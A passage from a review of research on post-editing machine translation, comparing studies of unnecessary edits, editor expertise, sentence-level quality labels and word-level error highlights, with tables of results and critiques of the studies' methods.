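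Two experienced annotators had identified 31 errors in the plain version and 24 in the more idiomatic one. On average, the students left 49% of the errors in the plain version untouched and 71% of those in the idiomatic version. One English passage described a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic version referred to public opinion but left out "European", and three of the six students did not restore it.

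The fluency of the idiomatic version may have hidden its errors. But the two versions also contained different errors, and the groups were small enough that a few careful or careless students could have affected the result.

In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas asked 20 undergraduates to edit ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a short German news item about inflation. They recorded 132 instances in which a student changed the text or left an error in it. Students corrected an error in 37 instances (28%) and replaced acceptable wording with other acceptable wording in another 37. They made correct text wrong in 28 (21%), left an error unchanged in 23 (17%), and replaced one error with another in the remaining 7.

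Most purely preferential changes concerned terminology or style, while the errors students left in place most often concerned tense. All the recorded instances came from 12 of the 20 students. The researchers suggest that the other eight made only correct and necessary changes, but their scheme should have recorded those changes as corrections. They did not interview these students, and they acknowledge that some may have put little effort into the task.

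Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who edited French translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 experts in that field. The other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics, whom the researchers call translators. The researchers asked both groups to make the texts suitable for publication in a French-language journal.

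The next table compares these studies using percentages calculated from their published counts. A range means that two annotators classified the same edits differently.

| Study and editors | Changes to acceptable text, as a share of all changes | Share of those that introduced an error | Machine errors left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi, 5 students | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| Koponen and colleagues, 33 students, neural output | 37% | 8% | 4% |
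| Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 12 students | 61–63% | 23–27% | 57–60% |
| Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 20 students | 60% | 43% | 34% |
| Minder and colleagues, 16 subject experts | 32% | 25% | 19% |
| Minder and colleagues, 4 translators | 25% | 35% | 37% |

The students in the Finnish studies missed far fewer errors, perhaps because ungrammatical Finnish is easy to notice. But fluency does not explain the whole difference, because the Finnish analysts counted individual words and used the light standard, so they ignored faults of style that other annotators may have marked.

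Better output raises the share of changes that are unnecessary, even if editors behave as before. Suppose an editor corrects every error and also makes 20 unnecessary changes per 1,000 words. If the machine makes 80 errors per 1,000 words, 20% of the changes are unnecessary. If it makes 20, the share rises to 50%. To find out whether people over-edit more than they used to, researchers need the number of unnecessary changes per 1,000 words as well as their share.

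### Does expertise reduce over-editing?

Professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate over-editing. *Analysing Post-Editing Performance* (de Almeida and O'Brien, 2010) studied six professional translators and found that the most experienced were the fastest but also made the most preferential changes. With so few participants, the result may be due to individual habits.

Knowledge of the subject helped more clearly in the 2026 comparison. On the same 24 texts, the subject experts made 99 acceptable changes to text that was already acceptable, about twice as many as the translators (49). But the experts left only 68 errors untouched, while the translators left 131. On a scale where 100 means no errors, the raw translations scored 62 on average, the translators' versions 78 and the experts' versions 87.

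Minder and colleagues suggest that the translators may have followed the usual advice to make only necessary changes, or lacked the knowledge to recognise some errors. The researchers had also encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own publications, so some changes that look preferential may have brought the text closer to what its author meant.

Training can improve error correction without making people work faster. *Student post-editing corpora* (Lefer and Bodart, 2025) compared texts that master's students had edited in the first and second years of their course. Successful corrections rose from 27 to 54 per 1,000 words and punctuation marks, while missed errors fell from 26 to 22. When students changed correct text, they also improved it more often and made slightly fewer pointless changes. But they took longer, spending 16 minutes per 100 words instead of 13. The texts and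 some of the students differed between the two years, so training may not explain the whole change.

### Who decides that an edit is unnecessary?

In most of these studies, the researchers themselves decided which changes were necessary. Koponen and colleagues checked how consistently they did so. They first discussed three of the edited texts together and listed the solutions they would accept. Two of them then judged each of the other 30 texts. On average, they agreed on the correctness of 95% of edits and the necessity of 90%.

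Chance alone would produce more agreement on correctness than on necessity, so the difference between the two agreement rates doesn't mean that necessity was harder to judge consistently. About 94% of all edits were correct, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 89% of the time. The edits divided almost evenly into necessary and unnecessary, so random labels for necessity would match only about 50% of the time. The researchers' 90% agreement on necessity is therefore a good result, but they had already agreed on the rules. Another team with different rules might have reached different totals.

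In Scourneau and De Faria Pires' experiment, the result depended on which of the two annotators judged the edits. They found similar totals of unnecessary edits, 83 and 88, but the first found more in the idiomatic version (46 against 37) and the second found more in the plain version (57 against 31). The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more fluent output leads to more or fewer unnecessary edits.

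The definition of "unnecessary" also varies. Koponen and Salmi count any change to correct wording as unnecessary. Like Lefer and Bodart, Scourneau and De Faria Pires use a system that divides such changes into those that improve the text, those that make no difference and those that introduce an error. Under this system, only changes that make no difference are unnecessary. About a quarter of the changes in the editorial experiment were unnecessary by this definition, compared with more than 60% by Koponen and Salmi's.

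Whether an edit counts as unnecessary can also depend on the brief. The Finnish text addressed the reader sometimes in the singular and sometimes in the plural. The analysts counted changes that made this consistent as unnecessary because the students were doing a light post-edit, but they note that consistency would matter more in full post-editing. In Lefer and Bodart's classrooms, the teacher marks only the errors that students could reasonably be expected to find, so the number of necessary edits depends partly on the level of the class.

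Counting edits word by word can turn a single preference into several unnecessary edits. If an editor replaces a verb in a Finnish text, the nouns that go with it may need different endings. Koponen and Salmi counted these further changes as unnecessary if the editor could have chosen a verb that didn't require them.

Comparing several people's edits of the same sentence can help separate personal taste from wider agreement. Only one of the 33 students in the larger Finnish study replaced a particular Finnish word for "how" with a synonym, which suggests a personal preference. If nearly everyone makes the same optional change, the original may be correct but awkward to read. Koponen and colleagues use the translation scholar Robin's classification, which treats changes for readability as optional and changes based only on personal preference as pointless. They suggest that some of the common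 changes to the rule-based output were optional in this sense.

### What needless changes do to the text

In the editorial experiment, about a third of the changes to text without marked errors improved it, 40% made no difference and a quarter introduced an error. An instruction to leave all such text alone would therefore have prevented some improvements as well as new errors.

The students in the inflation study improved their texts much less. ChatGPT's translations contained 67 recorded errors, of which the students corrected 37. But they also introduced 28 errors into correct text, so the final versions still contained 58. Lefer and Bodart report that students' edited texts are sometimes worse than the raw machine translation.

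These errors add to the time lost through checking. In the earlier example, changing one good sentence in four took an average of 10 seconds per good sentence checked. Suppose that one in ten of those changes also introduced an error that wasted 600 seconds, the same as a missed error. The average would rise to 25 seconds, and the threshold for checking would rise from 4.9% to 7.2%. The increase would be smaller if most of the new errors were minor.

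## Experiments with a quality label on each sentence

A quality label on a good sentence could reduce checking, editing or both. Liu and colleagues suggest that labels prevent preferential edits, which are changes made for taste rather than to fix an error. The students in their experiment took a quarter less time with labels than without, but the researchers did not count edits. In two earlier experiments that measured editing, labels made little difference to how much people changed.

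### Letter grades for student translators

The 31 participants were first-year master's students of translation at a Chinese university. In 2022, each of them fully post-edited Baidu Translate's Chinese translations of four short English news texts. A week later they edited four more texts, with an automatic YiCAT grade (A, B or C) beside each segment. The two sets were similar in length (304 and 295 words), readability and translation quality. The researchers explained the grades, warned that they could be wrong and did not allow dictionaries.

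The students took 1.27 seconds per word without grades and 0.95 with them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), as chance alone would produce one at least this large about 2% of the time. The students spent about four seconds less on a sentence of average length when it had a grade.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the saving depended on the quality of the output or the student's expertise. Three other students had rated each segment as needing little, moderate or extensive editing. The saving did not differ significantly between medium-quality and high-quality segments (p = 0.54). Only one segment was of low quality, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. The saving also did not differ significantly between the 8 students with a higher professional certificate and the 23 with a lower one (p = 0.80).

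The grades may not have caused the saving. Every student did the labelled task second, so practice could have made them faster, especially as they had little experience of post-editing and the unlabelled task took only about six and a half minutes at their average speed. A warm-up before each task would have reduced the effect of practice but might not have removed it. The labelled texts may also have been easier to edit, even though they matched the others in length and readability. The researchers could have ruled out both explanations by giving half the students the labelled task first and by showing each text with labels to some students and without them to others.

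The timing method matters most for good sentences. Students had to type a "1" after each segment they accepted, which added a little work to the sentences that an A label should let people accept at once. If a student forgot to type it, the software failed to record one of the quickest decisions.

Liu and colleagues' suggestion about preferential edits remains untested. They did not count edits, and less careful reading would also have reduced the time per word. They did not analyse the times by grade either, so it is unclear whether students worked faster on the A segments in particular. They also did not assess the finished translations, and a student who trusted an A and skipped the source would have saved time even if the sentence contained an error.

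*Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment inaccurately. It says that "Liu et al. (2025)" used human ratings in place of automatic scores, and found gains only for high-quality segments and differences between levels of expertise. Its reference list shows that this is the same paper. But the students saw automatic grades, and the researchers used human ratings only to match the texts and sort the segments for analysis. The saving did not differ significantly with either quality or expertise.

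### Coloured flags for professional translators

Turchi, Negri and Federico had already run a better-controlled test in *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (2015). Four professional translators edited an Italian machine translation of an English software manual. They edited the first 542 segments without labels, and the researchers used these edits to train a separate quality estimator for each translator. A green flag meant that the estimator expected an HTER of 0.4 or less, so correcting the machine translation should be faster than translating the segment from scratch. A red flag meant that it expected a higher HTER, so translating from scratch should be faster.

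Each translator then edited the remaining 847 segments, half with coloured flags and half with grey flags that gave no information. Each segment had a coloured flag for two of the translators and a grey flag for the other two. Practice and the choice of text therefore could not favour the coloured flags, whereas they could have favoured the grades in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The average time was 9.6 seconds per word with grey flags and 8.1 with coloured ones, a 16% reduction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The averages were unstable because one translator took 2.3 seconds per word and another 13.8. Also, 48 segments took more than 30 seconds per word, perhaps because a translator had been interrupted.

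To reduce the influence of such cases, the researchers adjusted the times for each translator's usual speed and variability. They then compared the adjusted times of pairs of translators who had worked on the same segment, one with a coloured flag and the other with a grey one. The translator with the coloured flag was faster in 51.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the colour had no effect. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039) but tiny.

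The flags clearly helped only on sentences of 6 to 20 words that needed moderate editing (an HTER between 0.2 and 0.5). On these, translators saved an average of 0.66 seconds per word, or about eight seconds on a 12-word sentence. The researchers found no significant benefit on shorter or longer sentences, or on those with an HTER of 0.1 or less. But they looked at three ranges of length and ten levels of HTER, and with that many comparisons, one or two differences are likely to reach significance by chance.

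There is good reason to expect a benefit in the middle range, which includes the cut-off of 0.4, where it is hardest to judge whether to correct a sentence or start again. A flag can speed up that decision, and the researchers attribute the savings to this. But the manual's translation came from a statistical system of the time. If a current system rarely produces a sentence bad enough to discard, translators have fewer such decisions to make and flags can save less time.

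The flags also did not show whether a sentence was safe to accept without a check. Even a perfectly accurate estimator would have given the Thursday sentence a green flag, because its HTER was only 0.1.

### Do green labels reduce editing?

Turchi and colleagues also compared the amount of editing, because they worried that translators might treat a green flag as approval and make too few changes. The professional translators edited almost the same amount with coloured flags (HTER 0.239) as with grey ones (0.241). The researchers concluded that the translators had corrected whatever needed correcting, regardless of the colour. HTER can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish necessary corrections from changes of preference.

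These averages combine green and red flags. Green flags might have reduced editing while red ones increased it, because translators may start again when they see a red flag. About three-quarters of the flags were green. If green flags lowered HTER by 0.02 on the sentences they marked, red flags would have had to raise it by about 0.05 on theirs to produce the same overall result. That is possible, but the researchers did not report separate figures for the two colours.

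*Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* (Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) did report separate figures. The researchers used Microsoft's Bing Translator to translate 40 segments from the Wikipedia article on Paraguay and 40 from the one on Bolivia into Portuguese. Six people with experience of translation and post-editing rated how much work each segment needed. The researchers averaged the ratings and labelled 24 segments green (little or no editing), 41 amber (some editing) and 15 red (complete retranslation).

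Thirty-three translation students then edited the texts, with labels on one text and none on the other. The researchers varied both the order of the texts and which of them had labels, so practice should not have favoured either condition. The results for each colour were:

| Text and label | Seconds per segment, labels off | Seconds per segment, labels on | HTER, labels off | HTER, labels on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
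| Paraguay, green | 37.6 | 38.0 | 0.236 | 0.262 |
| Paraguay, amber | 56.3 | 62.9 | 0.203 | 0.194 |
| Paraguay, red | 49.2 | 49.5 | 0.249 | 0.244 |
| Bolivia, green | 29.1 | 28.9 | 0.107 | 0.129 |
| Bolivia, amber | 62.7 | 61.5 | 0.196 | 0.241 |
| Bolivia, red | 73.7 | 82.5 | 0.201 | 0.247 |

Green labels saved no time on either text. Students edited green segments slightly more, as measured by HTER (an edit-rate metric), when they could see the label, which suggests that green labels did not strongly discourage editing. Moorkens and colleagues found that showing the labels made no significant difference to editing.

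The results are too uncertain to rule out a small reduction. A logging fault lost the data for 22 of the 65 completed tasks. The paper's HTER figures for the Paraguay text are also inconsistent, because the average for all segments without labels (0.173) is lower than the average for any of the three colours. The figures for the Bolivia text don't have this problem.

The instructions may also have reduced the labels' effect. The researchers told the students to ignore stylistic problems and aim for medium quality, so students who followed the instructions would already have avoided many preferential edits. A green label might have more effect on people doing a full post-edit who feel free to polish the text, as Liu and colleagues' students may have done.

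To test the claim directly, researchers would need to compare edits to the same good sentences with and without a green label, and classify each edit as necessary or unnecessary, as Koponen and colleagues did for unlabelled output. Neither Turchi and colleagues nor Moorkens and colleagues did this. Their results are evidence against a large overall reduction in editing, but labels could still have changed which edits people made.

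Labels did affect how some individuals worked. In screen recordings, Moorkens and colleagues saw several students hold the mouse over the "submit" button when they reached a green segment. Moorkens's later chapter *Eye-Tracking as a Measure of Cognitive Effort for Post-Editing of Machine Translation* adds eye-tracking data from the ten students with the most complete records. Some of them did not look at the source at all when the label was green, although there was no real difference on average. Skipping the source saves time but leaves almost no chance of catching an error like "Thursday". On a good sentence, HTER would not reflect this change in behaviour.

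### What inaccurate labels did

One of Moorkens and colleagues' green labels was clearly wrong. The segment contained two sentences because of a processing error and needed heavy editing. Students took 55 seconds to edit it without the label and 71 seconds with it, while the average green segment in that text took about 29 seconds. The researchers suggest that the conflict between the label and the work required may have slowed the students. A difference on a single segment is weak evidence, since a few slow students could have caused it.

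Turchi and colleagues examined wrong labels across their whole experiment. Their flags were right about 80% of the time, judged by whether the HTER of the edited segment fell on the predicted side of 0.4. If about three-quarters of the segments really were worth correcting, as the flags implied, a flag that was always green would have been right almost as often, about 75% of the time.

Wrong flags explain only part of the weak result. When the researchers removed the pairs with a wrong flag, the coloured flags helped slightly more, especially on long sentences. But the benefit was still significant only for medium-length sentences with an HTER above 0.1, and even in the best case, editing was faster with the coloured flag in only about 56% of pairs.

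Label accuracy matters more in two related papers. In *Questing for quality estimation a user study*, Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan (2017) had professional translators translate from scratch, post-edit without labels and post-edit with them. They concluded that quality information improves efficiency when it is accurate. *The Role of Machine Translation Quality Estimation in the Post-Editing Workflow* (Béchara, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion with four professionals who had 3 to 14 years of experience. The papers share three authors and use the same three conditions, so they may not be independent evidence.

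Béchara and colleagues used traffic-light colours to label machine translations of technical documentation from the software company Autodesk. The colours depended on a predicted fuzzy match score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how similar the machine translation is to a reference translation. Translators know such scores from translation memories. A prediction above 75 meant the segment was good enough to edit.

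According to figures from the paper's drafts, quoted in its published peer reviews, average time fell from 2.9 to 2.4 seconds per word with labels, and translators made 0.4 fewer keystrokes per word. One reviewer noted that labels reduced both time and typing for only two of the four translators.

The effect of accuracy was also less clear than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They called a prediction accurate if it was within 10% of the observed score. In an early draft, they reported little or no average difference between accurate and inaccurate predictions. After revising their analysis, they concluded that accurate labels can save time and effort whatever the quality of the output, and that labels in general are useful when the output is poor.

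Their definition of "inaccurate" may have weakened the comparison, because it could cover both harmless and seriously misleading labels. A predicted score of 95 for a segment that actually scored 80 would count as inaccurate, even though both scores are above the cut-off and would lead to the same advice to edit. A reviewer made a related objection, that a prediction 12% too low should matter much less to a translator than one 40% too low.

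The segments with accurate predictions may also have been easier to translate. Their edited versions were the closest to the reference translations. The researchers took this as a sign that speed had not harmed quality, but it would also happen if quality estimation worked best on simple sentences. A reviewer pointed out that they had controlled for sentence length but not for other sources of difficulty. A fairer test would give some translators an accurate label and others an inaccurate one for the same sentence.

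Teixeira and O'Brien (2017), in *The Impact of MT Quality Estimation on Post-Editing Effort*, compared four conditions: no quality score, an accurate score, an inaccurate score and a score based on human judgements. Twenty professional translators edited Spanish machine translations of English news texts. The type of score made no significant difference to time, keystrokes or eye movements. Translators worked faster and typed less on segments with higher scores, but they might have done so even without the scores, because better translations need less editing.

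Inaccurate labels have therefore not clearly slowed people down, although one student interviewed by Liu and colleagues felt that they did. The main risk is that someone who sees a false green label will work faster because they skip a check they needed to make. To measure this risk, researchers would have to put green labels on sentences with known critical errors and count how many errors reviewers missed. Liu and colleagues, Turchi and colleagues, and Moorkens and colleagues did not do this, so their results can't show whether people who saved time with labels did so by working less accurately.

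### Why the results disagree

The table below compares five of the experiments. It omits Parra Escartín and colleagues' results because they may overlap with Béchara and colleagues'.

| Study | Editors | Text | Time without and with labels | Editing without and with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31 students | News | 1.27 and 0.95 seconds per word, significant | Not counted |
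| Turchi and colleagues | 4 professionals | Software manual | 9.6 and 8.1 seconds per word, not significant | HTER 0.241 and 0.239 |
| Moorkens and colleagues | 33 students | Encyclopaedia articles | 47.8 and 50.7 seconds per segment (Paraguay); 54.0 and 53.9 (Bolivia) | HTER 0.173 and 0.164 (Paraguay); 0.163 and 0.198 (Bolivia) |
| Béchara and colleagues | 4 professionals | Technical documentation | 2.9 and 2.4 seconds per word, mixed across translators | 0.4 fewer keystrokes per word with labels |
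| Teixeira and O’Brien | 20 professionals | News | No significant difference | No significant difference in keystrokes |

Small samples are one reason for the disagreement. With four translators, one person's habits can determine the average, especially when the slowest takes six times as long per word as the fastest. Hundreds of segments make the estimate for each translator more precise but do not show how other translators would respond. Moorkens and colleagues had more participants but only 24 green segments, and they lost a third of their logs.

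The type of text does not fully explain the pattern. Both experiments on technical material found some benefit for professionals, while Moorkens and colleagues found none on encyclopaedia articles and Teixeira and O’Brien found none on news. But Liu and colleagues, who also used news texts, reported the largest proportional saving. Their design had the weakest control over practice, whereas Moorkens and colleagues, who also studied students, varied the order. Practice may therefore account for some of the difference between their results. The two experiments also used different languages, translation systems and labels, so comparing them cannot establish whether it does.

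Label accuracy varied too. Moorkens and colleagues' six raters all agreed on only 13 of the 80 segments, and the average ratings were only moderately related to how long the students took. Students who noticed that the labels were unreliable would have had reason to ignore them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the YiCAT grades were. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Teixeira and O'Brien found no significant benefit even from accurate scores.

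Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistics. Turchi and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared average times, but a significant one when they counted how often each condition was faster. These results are compatible because a few very slow segments can obscure a small difference in averages but have little effect on the count. A significant count shows only that the condition with coloured flags was faster more often than chance would predict, not how much time the flags saved. Béchara and colleagues added proper significance tests during revision, after reviewers had repeatedly asked for them.

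Neither of two other results often cited as evidence for labels isolates their effect. In 2014, Huang and colleagues reported a 10% gain in productivity. Liu and colleagues point out that the 2014 study compared translators who had both machine output and labels with translators who had neither, so the gain could have come entirely from the machine output. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that translators worked faster with IntelliCAT, a tool that combines sentence scores with word highlights, suggested translations and links between matching words. Any of these features could have been responsible.

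### Good, middling and poor output

There is only weak evidence that labeling good output saves time. Moorkens and colleagues found that green segments took almost the same time with the labels on or off. Turchi and colleagues found no significant saving where HTER was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues found an overall saving that included high-quality segments, but practice may have contributed to it. If a reviewer still has to read the whole sentence and compare it with the source, a green label can save only the time spent deciding that nothing needs to change. It saves more if the reviewer skips the comparison because of it, as some of Moorkens's students did.

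The best evidence that labels help is for output of middling quality, and it comes from Turchi and colleagues' medium-length sentences. Moorkens and colleagues did not find the same benefit on amber segments, where students took 6.6 seconds longer with labels on one text and 1.2 seconds less on the other. An amber label also leaves the reviewer with most of the work, because it indicates that something probably needs fixing but not what or where. A reviewer who starts reading the sentence would soon see that it needs fixing, even without the label.

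A label could save time on poor output by letting the translator discard it without studying it. Béchara and colleagues concluded that labels were important for output with a fuzzy match score of 75 or less. Moorkens and colleagues' students saved no time on red segments, and on the Bolivia text they took 9 seconds longer with the labels on. Liu and colleagues could not test poor output because they had only one such segment.

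These categories are based on different measures. Turchi and colleagues classified output by how much translators had edited it, Moorkens and colleagues by how much work raters expected it to need, and Béchara and colleagues by its similarity to a reference. A sentence could therefore be poor by one measure and middling by another. For example, the review that begins "Do buy this product" needs only one insertion, but a rater who noticed the missing "not" might give it a low score.

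Liu and colleagues interpret their non-significant interaction as a sign that labels help equally with medium-quality and high-quality output. The interaction here is the difference between the time labels save on medium-quality segments and the time they save on high-quality ones. If there are too few data to measure this difference precisely, the result will usually be non-significant even when the two savings are unequal.

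The overall saving was 0.32 seconds per word, and the test result implies a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of about 0.14. If the segments were split evenly between medium and high quality, the standard error for the difference between the two savings would be about twice that, or 0.27. By this rough calculation, the difference would have to be about 0.54 seconds per word to reach significance, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one.

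If labels saved 0.59 seconds per word on medium-quality segments and only 0.05 on high-quality ones, the average saving would still be 0.32, but an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference about half the time. This calculation is approximate because Liu and colleagues transformed the times before analysing them, and an uneven split would make the estimate less precise. Their result is therefore compatible with equal savings, almost no saving on high-quality segments, or a larger saving on high-quality segments than on medium-quality ones.

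### Students and professionals

The same caution applies to expertise. Liu and colleagues compared students in the same year of the same course, none of whom had worked as a professional translator. Students with the higher certificate worked significantly faster overall, so the certificates did reflect a difference in skill. But a similar saving in these two groups does not show how a translator with ten years of experience would respond. In the analysis that included expertise, the overall saving was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

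Separate experiments don't show a clear pattern by experience either. Students saved time with labels in Liu and colleagues' experiment but not in Moorkens and colleagues'. Among professionals, Turchi and colleagues found a small benefit under some conditions, Teixeira and O'Brien found none, and Béchara and colleagues found that three of four translators worked faster with labels. Liu and colleagues note that this happened despite the translators' different levels of experience, but with only four people, the effect of experience can't be separated from that of individual habits.

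Professionals and students may respond differently to the labels. A student who is unsure whether a sentence is correct may gain more from a reliable label, but is also less able to recognise a false one. A professional may judge the sentence so quickly that the label adds nothing, or may feel confident enough to stop editing when the label agrees with that judgement. To test this, researchers would need to give both groups the same sentences and labels, and recruit enough people in each group to measure the difference in time saved between the groups as well as the overall average.

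## Experiments with highlighted words

Highlighting individual words could help reviewers find an error faster than labeling the whole sentence, because it shows them where to look. But a highlight on a correct word, such as "begins", might prompt a needless change, and reviewers who look mainly at highlighted words might miss an unmarked error, such as "Thursday".

Two experiments have compared professional translators working with and without highlights. The highlights did not make them consistently faster, but translators with highlights corrected more of the serious errors that the researchers had inserted. An older experiment only compared better highlights with worse ones, and later papers still cite its accuracy target.

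### Where the 80% threshold comes from

In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) asked how accurate highlights must be to help. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are highlighted).

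F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a translation has 10 wrong words and a cue highlights 12 words, 8 of which are wrong. Precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 73%. A cue that highlighted every word would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would be low too.

The best systems of the time had an F1 of about 60% to 63%, so the researchers had to simulate better ones to study them. They began with translations in which every word was already correctly labelled "OK" or "BAD", then reversed some labels to imitate a real system's mistakes. They reversed the labels of nouns more often than those of adverbs, because a real system had mislabelled 48% of nouns but only 3% of adverbs. To simulate each higher level of accuracy, they reversed fewer labels.

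Their published formula multiplies the real system's error rate for each type of word by its F1 and divides by the target F1. For nouns at the 95% level, this gives an error rate of 0.48 × 63.5 ÷ 95, or 32%. Nouns made up about a third of all words, so mislabeled nouns alone would make up about a tenth of all words, which is too many for an F1 of 95%. The researchers may have applied the formula differently, but the accuracy of their simulated highlights is uncertain.

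Sixteen professional translators and one translation student edited German translations of 32 English segments from Wikipedia, in which the software coloured each word red or green. Everyone saw real highlights with an F1 of 63.5% and simulated ones at 75%, 85% and 95%, and the researchers varied which texts had which level of accuracy. People edited faster with more accurate highlights, and every difference between levels was significant except between 85% and 95%. Their finished translations also came closer to the reference translation at each higher level of accuracy.

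Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 of at least 80% to support post-editing, but they did not test highlights at 80%. Participants rated helpfulness on a nine-point scale, giving an average of 3.25 to highlights with an F1 of 75% and 7 to those with an F1 of 85%. A straight line between these two averages crosses the scale's neutral midpoint at about 80%.

The researchers also didn't test plain text without highlights, to keep the design manageable. People worked faster with good highlights than with bad ones, but the experiment can't show whether the real highlights slowed them down compared with plain text, or whether even the best ones sped them up.

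The quality result is partly circular. More accurate highlights mark more of the places where the machine's version differs from the reference, so editing the marked words tends to bring the text closer to the reference. The researchers acknowledge this and call for human judgements of quality. They also report the same test statistic for time and for quality, F(3, 31) = 2.92. That is roughly the minimum needed for significance, so it probably isn't the result of either test, and it doesn't show how strong the effects were.

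### Highlights from models and from other translators

Sarti and colleagues included the comparison with plain text. Of the 42 professionals in *QE4PE*, six edited the texts in advance so that the researchers could build highlights from their changes, 24 did the main task and 12 judged the results. The main task had 325 segments, about half from biomedical abstracts and half from social media posts. Twelve people edited an Italian translation and twelve a Dutch one, in four conditions:

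- **No highlights.**
- **Consensus highlights**, on text that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed.
- **XCOMET highlights**, from the model trained on errors that people had marked.
- **Uncertainty highlights**, on words to which the translation model gave unstable probabilities.

Each condition had only three translators per language. The researchers used a warm-up task to sort people by speed and put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each group. This balanced the groups for speed but not for how much each person liked to edit.

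The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of highlights on output that hardly needs editing. The researchers used XCOMET to select documents with 3 to 20 suspected errors, which excluded documents that looked almost clean.

No type of highlight consistently made people faster. Translators who were fast in the warm-up remained fast in every condition. The researchers' statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time, but 41% when they removed the identity of the translator and the segment.

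Highlights seemed to slow translators down on some types of text and speed them up on others. After the main task, everyone edited more texts without highlights, which gave the researchers a normal pace for each person. Compared with that pace, two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights had been slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds had been faster with them on social media posts, some working three times as fast. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but quickly fix a highlighted awkward phrase in a post. The comparison is rough, because the final task used different texts and contained only 257 words of biomedical material.

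The paper is inconsistent about how highlights affected the Italian translators' speed. Its text states that highlights significantly increased their editing speed, but in its statistical model of editing time, the coefficients for highlights in Italian, compared with Dutch, are positive, which would mean longer times. Longer times would also be easier to explain, since the Italian translators with highlights edited much more than those without.

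### Do highlights find problems or provoke edits?

The Italian translators changed 5% of the text without highlights and between 12% and 16% with them. The Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and between 9% and 11% with them. The highlights may have led the Italians to problems they would otherwise have missed, or prompted them to change acceptable text.

To separate these possibilities, Sarti and colleagues took the edits of translators who had never seen highlights and checked where the highlights would have been. If these translators had changed that text more than the rest, the highlights must mark text that people want to change anyway. Comparing their edits with those of translators who did see the highlights then gives an estimate of the effect of showing them.

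The first two numeric columns in the table show the share of highlighted text that translators changed. The last two show how many times as likely they were to change highlighted text as unhighlighted text.

| Language and highlights | Changed, highlights hidden | Changed, highlights shown | Ratio, hidden | Ratio, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 18% | 37% | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Italian, XCOMET | 14% | 28% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
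| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Dutch, consensus | 28% | 26% | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 28% | 24% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Highlights placed at random gave a ratio of about 1.2 in both languages. All three types of highlight had higher ratios than that even when nobody could see them, so they did mark text that translators were more likely to change.

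Showing the highlights roughly doubled how much of the highlighted text the Italian translators changed, but they also changed more of the other text. The consensus highlights covered 1,500 of every 10,000 characters. Translators who couldn't see them changed about 270 of those 1,500 characters and 230 of the other 8,500. Those who could see them changed about 555 and 645, so about 415 of the 700 additional characters changed were outside the highlights. With XCOMET highlights, about 85% of the additional editing was outside them.

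A direct reaction to highlighted words therefore explains less than half of the increase. The highlights may have made the translators more suspicious of the whole text. The translators in those groups may also tend to edit more, with or without highlights.

The paper's breakdown by speed helps test this second explanation. Since each group had one translator at each speed, each figure for people without highlights describes one person. Readers can use the published totals to calculate the averages for people with highlights.

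| Translators | Text changed without highlights (one person) | Text changed with highlights (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, fast | 4% | 9% |
| Italian, average | 10% | 19% |
| Italian, slow | 4% | 16% |
| Dutch, fast | 5% | 5% |
| Dutch, average | 26% | 10% |
| Dutch, slow | 14% | 15% |

The whole decrease in editing among the Dutch translators comes from one person, who worked without highlights and changed about a quarter of the text. The other two Dutch translators without highlights changed about 9% on average, about the same as those with highlights. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that highlights reduce editing.

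The heavy editor also affects the overlay test. Without seeing the highlights, the fast Dutch translator was about five times as likely to change text in the highlighted spans as other text, but the heavy editor was less than twice as likely. The heavy editor's low ratio helps explain why the Dutch ratios were low when the highlights were hidden. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the contrast between the two languages, but one translator's habits could account for much of it.

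The Italian increase is harder to dismiss because it appears at all three speeds. But only three people in the comparison worked without highlights, and all three may have been people who make few edits anyway.

### Were the extra Italian edits unnecessary?

If the Italian translators were over-editing, their additional changes should have removed few errors. Annotators marked the errors in 148 segments, in the raw translation and every edited version. The error counts below are averages across the three translators in each condition.

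| Language and condition | Text changed | Major errors left | Minor errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, raw output | – | 55 | 95 |
| Italian, no highlights | 5% | 19 | 79 |
| Italian, consensus | 12% | 6 | 38 |
| Italian, XCOMET | 16% | 28 | 71 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 77 |
| Dutch, raw output | – | 39 | 95 |
| Dutch, no highlights | 14% | 24 | 77 |
| Dutch, consensus | 10% | 32 | 88 |
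| Dutch, XCOMET | 9% | 30 | 104 |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 11% | 18 | 66 |

Italian translators with consensus highlights left 13 fewer major errors and 41 fewer minor ones than those without highlights, so at least some of their additional edits corrected real errors.

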